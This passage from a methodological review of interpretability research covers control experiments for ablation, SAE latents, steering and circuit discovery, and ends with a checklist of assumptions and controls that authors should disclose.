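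Removing L2B4 damages MambaVision-T more than removing any other single block, but shuffled disturbances there do at least as much damage. An ordinary ablation study would therefore rank L2B4 first because the network is fragile at that point, not because of what the block computes. Across the 12 blocks, the average content effect (the difference between real removal and the shuffled control) is −0.016 points, and only for L3B3 does removal do significantly more damage than the control. The attention blocks' contribution shows up when all six are removed together, which does far more damage than the control.

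In the two group rows, the blocks within a stage share one shuffle. If each block is shuffled separately, the disturbances no longer line up and the null for the attention group causes a drop of only 4.22 points, which would have exaggerated the content effect. Sharing the shuffle also matters for pairs of blocks. In three of the four pairs with the strongest joint effects, shared-shuffle nulls reproduced nearly all of the drop beyond the sum of the two blocks' separate drops.

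Ablating a single block did only 0.34 points of damage on average in MambaVision-T, against 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so the content effects in MambaVision-T could hardly have been large. The typical content effect was 20% of the damage in MambaVision-T, 24% in Swin-T and 91% in DeiT-Small. This measure ignores the sign of $C$, so the DeiT-Small figure includes the first layer, where the null was much more harmful than the ablation. Shuffling can move large values into positions where values are normally small, so Kousar and Zia check it against sign flips. One shuffle also isn't enough. For the first block of Swin-T, a single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points and ten gave 0.32.

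Kousar and Zia ran these nulls only on image classifiers. The method doesn't depend on images, and each shuffle takes one extra forward pass, so it would be easy to add to an ablation study of a language model.

### Control sets matched for activity

Removing an SAE latent that is active on every prompt may do more damage than removing one that is rarely active, whatever either represents. Randomly chosen latents are therefore a weak control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared its chosen latents with others of similar activity.

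The researchers used three types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B and four tasks in which the prompt itself supplies the rule, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of examples and met a similar requirement within most groups of prompts. They then zeroed all the selected latents together at the last token and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. For each combination of task and SAE, they also drew 20 control sets of other latents to remove, each the same size as the selected set and similar in activation frequency and average strength. The intact model answered every test example correctly.

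| Task and SAE type | Latents removed | Accuracy, chosen set | Average accuracy, control sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Assigning a label from trigger words, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing a rule about invented words, ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Completing a rule about invented words, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

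Removing the chosen latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 to 82.1 points. Subtracting the average drop in the controls leaves 2.6 to 75.2 points, which better estimates the effect specific to those latents. The smallest effect, for copying with the ReLU SAE, is real but modest.

Two details weaken the comparison slightly. The selection rule takes nearly every latent that is active on most of a task's examples, which leaves few equally frequent latents to use as controls, so the controls were probably only loosely matched on frequency. The reported p-values, as low as $10^{-16}$, come from a test of whether the average control differs from the chosen set, and they shrink as the experimenter draws more controls. A more direct test is to count how many control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one. If none of 20 does, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05, so a stronger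 claim needs more control sets.

### The specificity ratio

Matched controls compare the damage from different interventions on one behaviour. A specificity ratio compares the effects of one intervention on different outputs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, defines it for an SAE latent as

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

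A value near 1 means that removing the latent affected its target no more than it affected everything else.

Bal tested the ratio in a small network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each feature, Bal found the SAE latent with the most similar direction and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features were recovered, and the median ratio was 134. But two of the 22 latents were never active when their feature was present, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In a poorly trained SAE, 18 features were recovered, and three of their latents were never active. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77%, which comes from an earlier run and counts matched pairs that mostly fell below the similarity threshold.

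Two latents in the good SAE are silent because the network stores some features as opposite directions along one line, and the SAE assigns one latent to the whole line. A latent cannot be negative, so it is active for only one of the two features. Removing it has no effect on the other feature, so its ablation ratio for that feature is 0. But forcing it to a negative value raises the other feature's output with a ratio of 310. A latent can therefore be excellent for steering a feature but useless for detecting or removing it, so each use needs its own test.

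The ratios were much lower in a real model. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matching latents in a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with a looser similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a match. Their median ratio was 1.63 for ablation and 2.23 for steering, and both confidence intervals included values below 1. A test of seven latents in one layer shows little about SAEs in general, but it gives a reason not to assume that editing one latent affects only one concept.

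The ratio can also mislead when reported alone. An intervention that lowers the target by 0.01 and everything else by 0.0001 scores 100 but has almost no effect. A score of 0 can mean that the latent is weak or was already off. Experimenters should also report the target's change, how often the latent was active, and which other outputs they measured.

### Random directions, no-change runs and positive controls

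Steering experiments need random directions as a control, because many random directions passed Danilov and colleagues' test for a consistent effect. The random vectors should have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer and tokens. Shuffling the steering vector's entries or flipping their signs, as in Kousar and Zia's null controls, would also preserve its length. Researchers should report where the steering vector's effect falls among the effects of many random vectors.

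A no-change run uses the full experimental code but leaves the activations unchanged, for example by patching a clean activation back into the clean run or steering with strength 0. Any change in the output comes from a bug or a side effect of the procedure. When Kousar and Zia did this, every prediction stayed the same and the KL divergence was $8\times10^{-7}$. With an SAE, even an unedited reconstruction usually changes the output. Hoang and colleagues therefore measure the effects of single latents against a run that uses the unedited reconstruction, so the two runs differ only in the removed latent.

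A positive control checks that a method can find an effect where one must exist. Kousar and Zia also held constant the parameters that let Mamba blocks in image models respond differently to different inputs. This removed only 20% to 32% of the blocks' contribution, possibly because the intervention was too weak. To check, they applied the same code to a language model that had to repeat random tokens, a task that requires this ability. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to 0%, so the small effect in the image models was probably not a failure of the method.

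### Networks with a known answer

Controls can show that an effect is specific, but not that a search has found every important component. To check that, researchers need a network whose workings they already know, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles from short programs. InterpBench starts from such programs and trains transformers to follow the same circuits, which makes their weights less artificial than Tracr's.

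Compiled networks lack much of what makes real ones hard to analyse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and the rest of the network in the 129 Tracr programs from the InterpBench repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so two changes can interact only if a later step uses both, for example to compare two counts.

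When components don't interact, noising and denoising agree, so a method that uses only one of them can score perfectly on most of these programs and still miss redundant components in a real model. The measurements cover only the compiled programs, and the transformers that InterpBench trains to imitate them may have more interaction between components. A benchmark for redundancy should include components that can replace one another and components that work only together. Liu and Chen's planted routes are a good example to follow because the researchers knew which interventions depended on those routes.

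The indirect-object circuit is a more realistic known answer to check a method against, but it depends on Wang and colleagues' use of prompts with three unrelated names. If a search uses swapped names instead and leaves out the induction heads, it would be unfair to count that as an error.

*MIB* also includes language models whose mechanisms are not fully known. For circuits, it measures how closely circuits of increasing size reproduce the model's behaviour, so the scores depend on what replaces the removed activations. In its original 2025 results, gradient methods and learned masks did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of finding where a model represents a given variable, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE latents did no better than the model's raw activations. Distributed alignment search trains on the desired outcome and is also the method most likely to exploit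 a dormant direction.

### How stable and specific discovered circuits are

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, a search should find mostly the same components across examples of that task and different components on unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests both properties on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the highest gradient scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

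They measured consistency as the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

the damage from removing a task's own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five. The table gives results for the two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

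| Units | Median consistency (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent across a task's examples but hardly specific to the task, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but most of the neurons in one example's circuit did not recur across the task. SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so using smaller units did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

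The lack of specificity matters because most of the head-and-layer circuits had passed a common control, in which removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. Passing shows that the circuit contains important components, but they may be important for everything the model does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker. Removing another task's circuit is therefore a stricter control than removing a random set.

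The average gap doesn't show whether a particular circuit is specific, because there were exceptions in both directions. Removing only the components unique to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks compared. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects didn't change accuracy on that task.

The circuit a search finds can also depend on its settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. On the greater-than task in a Llama model, the researchers switched EAP-IG from summing scores across examples to taking their median, and also changed the replacement values. The overlap with the typical circuit fell to 0.086. If the two circuits were equally large, about 16% of each circuit's edges would also be in the other. On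 the indirect-object task, two variants of the method had an overlap of 0.071.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to noise in the edge scores, which makes each variant pick out different artefacts. Redundancy could produce the same pattern, because a search that needs only one of two duplicate routes may keep either. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by removing the two circuits separately and then together. If removing either circuit alone does little damage, but removing both does far more than an equally large random removal, the circuits probably contain duplicate routes, since noise alone would not produce that excess.

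A single discovered circuit is therefore one of many possible estimates. Before describing it, a researcher should repeat the search with resampled prompts, other reasonable settings and, if possible, a second method. Reporting how often each component appears is more informative than publishing one diagram, and it shows which parts of the explanation depend on the choice of prompts, settings or method rather than on the model.

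### Localisation and editing

Another way to check a method is to see whether its results help with a practical task. In a 2023 study, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the tracing result for that layer did. Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall to the middle MLP layers and then edited facts there, which suggested that tracing shows where to edit. Kousar and Zia cite the Hase study as a warning about localisation.

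This does not show that tracing finds the wrong layers. Tracing measures where restoring an activation brings back an existing answer, while editing requires a place where changing the weights can produce a new one. In the toy network, G affects the output only outside its natural range, so it would be a good place to edit but a bad place to look for the source of the output.

Makelov and colleagues' evidence that many edits work through a partly dormant direction fits this explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* separately warns that a weight matrix used for many tasks is a risky place for a narrow edit, even if it helps recall the fact. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites edits that reverted when the question was reworded. Anyone editing a model should therefore compare candidate layers directly, using rephrased questions and unrelated facts, and use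 tracing at most to suggest candidates.

### What authors should disclose

Two position papers from 2026 argue that many of these problems persist because researchers don't state what their causal claims assume. Lin and Liu (2026, *Position*) read ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Eight at least partly treated a good score, such as a large patching effect, as if it established that the explanation was correct.

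Their larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but it is less convincing because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section could not appear. One entry in the smaller audit is also questionable. It records no test that could have counted against the indirect-object circuit, although Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for completeness and reported that it failed.

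*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports using a language model to check whether 186 claims from 50 papers were worded more strongly than their methods supported. The model classified about half of them that way, and the average share in papers on circuit discovery was 64%. The classification is uncertain, since a second run of the same model gave an overall share of 42% instead of 54%, and agreement among seven models on the strength of the language fell short of the target set in advance. The researchers also stress that loose wording does not make a finding wrong.

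Lin and Liu acknowledge that required disclosures could become boilerplate. Specific entries are the best way to prevent this. The first six items below combine the requests made in the two papers, and the rest follow from the experiments with controls and repeated searches.

1. **Type of claim.** State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association, and name the method that supports it.
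2. **Quantity measured.** Define the effect exactly, including the score, the prompts and any averaging. "The importance of head 9.9" is not a defined quantity, but "the average fall in logit difference when its output comes from the matched prompt" is.
3. **Intervention.** Give the replacement value or steering strength, the layer and token positions, and the run that receives the change.
4. **Remaining alternatives.** List the explanations that would have produced the same results, such as a second circuit or another SAE that divides the feature differently.
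5. **Assumptions.** Number them, and give the evidence for each. For patching, they include that the patch opens no dormant route, that the circuit contains all the relevant paths, and that the score captures the behaviour.
6. **Tests of the assumptions.** For each important one, report a test, show how the result changes if the assumption fails, or state what finding would count against it. Then explain what would remain of the conclusion.
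7. **Controls.** Report the no-change run and the matched controls, with the number of draws and their spread as well as their average.
8. **Stability.** Report how the result varies across samples of prompts, search settings and methods, and whether the circuit damages its own task more than other tasks' circuits do.
9. **Wording.** Use "can be read from" for a probe and "changes the output when replaced" for an intervention. Avoid "the circuit" unless the tests rule out others, and define "controls", which some authors use for any steering effect and others for a much stronger claim.
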